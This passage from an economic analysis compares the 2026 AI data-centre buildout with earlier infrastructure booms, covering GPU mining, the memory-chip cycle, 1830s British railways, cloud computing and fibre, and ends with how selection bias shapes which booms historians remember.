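Miners' demand for graphics cards depended on the price of Ether, which collapsed in 2018. High utilisation would not have revealed this dependence, because miners had an incentive to run their cards day and night. Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45% lower than a year before. Analysts had repeatedly asked how much growth came from mining, to judge whether it would last. For AI hosts, the equivalent question is how much revenue comes from customers who pay with investors' money.

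Shortages also ended abruptly after the pandemic. From 2020 to 2022, many manufacturers ordered more chips than they needed because deliveries were slow, then used up their stocks when supply improved. Revenue at the memory maker Micron fell from about $31 billion in its 2022 financial year to about $15.5 billion the next, when the company lost nearly $6 billion. By 2025 its revenue had passed $37 billion. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Long-term demand for memory held up, but a company that had borrowed heavily in 2022 might have failed before sales recovered.

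### Railways and cloud computing

The builders in the British railway boom of the 1830s did earn a return. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that investors initially committed more than 8% of a year's GDP and eventually spent about twice that because of cost overruns. In the busiest years, 1838 and 1839, railway construction took about 2% of GDP, roughly the same share as AI infrastructure in 2026.

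Investors had to wait for their returns. An original shareholder in the London and South Western Railway expected to pay £50, but one who bought a proportional part of every new share issue had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843. The holding was then worth £172, and by late 1844 it paid dividends of almost 10% a year on the money invested, while government bonds yielded about 3%.

That line did better than most railways. Across 52 established railways, dividends rose from 4.3% of invested capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in 1847. Investors considered about 4% the minimum for a fairly safe share, so the average return was good but far from spectacular.

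The railways' financing helped them survive the wait. About three quarters of the money came from shareholders, and a railway with few passengers could skip dividends but not interest payments. Shareholders had also promised to pay for their shares in instalments, and in the worst years some paid other people to take their shares so they could escape the remaining instalments. The success of these lines then encouraged a much larger railway boom in the 1840s, in which investors lost about a third of their money.

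Cloud computing is a more recent example of demand recovering after customers tightened their budgets. In 2022 and 2023, businesses cut waste from their cloud bills. Growth in Amazon's cloud revenue fell from 37% in early 2022 to 12% in mid-2023, then recovered to 19% in 2024. Revenue never fell, and by 2026 it was nearly twice as high as in mid-2023. The effect of the caps that companies put on AI spending in 2026 could also be temporary. But cloud customers in 2022 were mostly running established systems they couldn't easily switch off, while many AI projects are still experiments.

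### How AI data centres compare

The next table compares AI data centres with the two best-documented networks above.

| | Fibre, 1997–2002 | Railways, 1830s | AI data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in use | 3–5% of fibre | No comparable figure | Hosts report being sold out, but publish little on actual use |
| Life of the asset | Decades for cable, much less for equipment | Decades | About five years for chips, longer for buildings and power |
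| Source of money | Mostly debt for new carriers, plus suppliers' loans | Mostly shareholders | Large hosts' profits, with growing debt and share sales |
| Efficiency gains | About 100-fold per strand in four years | Slow | Fast in both chips and software |
| Contracts | Customers cancelled equipment orders | Shareholders owed further instalments | Many are binding, but depend on two laboratories |

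AI infrastructure compares best with fibre on the share of capacity in use. Carriers laid fibre years before anyone needed it, whereas cloud hosts have customers waiting for most new chips. However, unused fibre costs little to keep. If demand arrives five years late, a cable that lasts 25 years has lost a fifth of its life, while an accelerator that lasts five has lost all of it.

Network equipment also aged quickly, so the contrast is only partial. Odlyzko argued that a 25-year contract for undersea capacity was useful for only about three years, because a customer whose traffic doubled every year would soon need almost ten times as much capacity. Much of the fibre from 2000 probably never carried traffic, because better fibre replaced it. But carriers could pull the new fibre through conduits they had already buried. A data centre's building and grid connection could outlast its first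 chips in the same way.

Short-lived chips are worse for their owners but shorten a glut. Suppose hosts have 200 units of capacity, customers want 100, and demand grows 20% a year. If hosts buy nothing new and a fifth of the original chips retire each year, capacity falls to 120 units after two years, while demand reaches 144. If no chips retired, demand would take almost four years to catch up with capacity.

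The companies that eventually profit from AI infrastructure may again not be the ones that paid for it. According to Matsuoka, a host with paid-off H100s can read a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data from a chip's memory for about 5 cents, compared with 17 cents for a host that buys new GB300s at 2026 prices. Anyone who bought chips cheaply from a bankrupt host would have a similar advantage, as the debt-free fibre carriers did.

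However, old chips take up electricity that newer ones could use better, whereas unused fibre doesn't get in the way of better fibre. Matsuoka calculates that a host short of power should replace an H100 with Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, once customers pay more than about 11 cents per petabyte, even though the H100 still covers its running costs.

Companies differ most in their financing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have large profits from other businesses and could survive a fall in prices like the one that ruined the fibre carriers. Specialist hosts that borrow to build are more like the carriers. Binding contracts protect both groups from cancelled orders like those Cisco faced, but not from customers going bankrupt, as Lucent's did.

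### Which booms people remember

Usage recovered or kept growing in every case above except cryptocurrency mining, but early investors often lost money. A handful of cases can't show how often this happens, because writers choose cases for how they ended. Odlyzko points out that Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, a standard history of financial crises, deliberately left out expansions that did not end in a crisis. Odlyzko also found that most standard works ignore or misdescribe the railway boom of the 1830s.

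Suppose 10 of 20 infrastructure booms repaid their investors and 10 did not. If historians wrote about nine of the failures but only three of the successes, 75% of the booms they covered would be failures. Defenders of AI spending select a success instead when they cite Amazon's cloud business.

Whether a boom looks like a success also depends on when someone judges it. By January 1840, investors had put £18.0 million into a group of British railways that excluded the three strongest lines, and the stock market valued those shares at £14.9 million. The railway boom could have looked like a failure that month, as the fibre boom could have looked like a success in 1999.

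To fairly estimate the odds that builders profit after an infrastructure shortage, researchers would list shortages before anyone knew how they would end, then record what the builders had earned ten years later.
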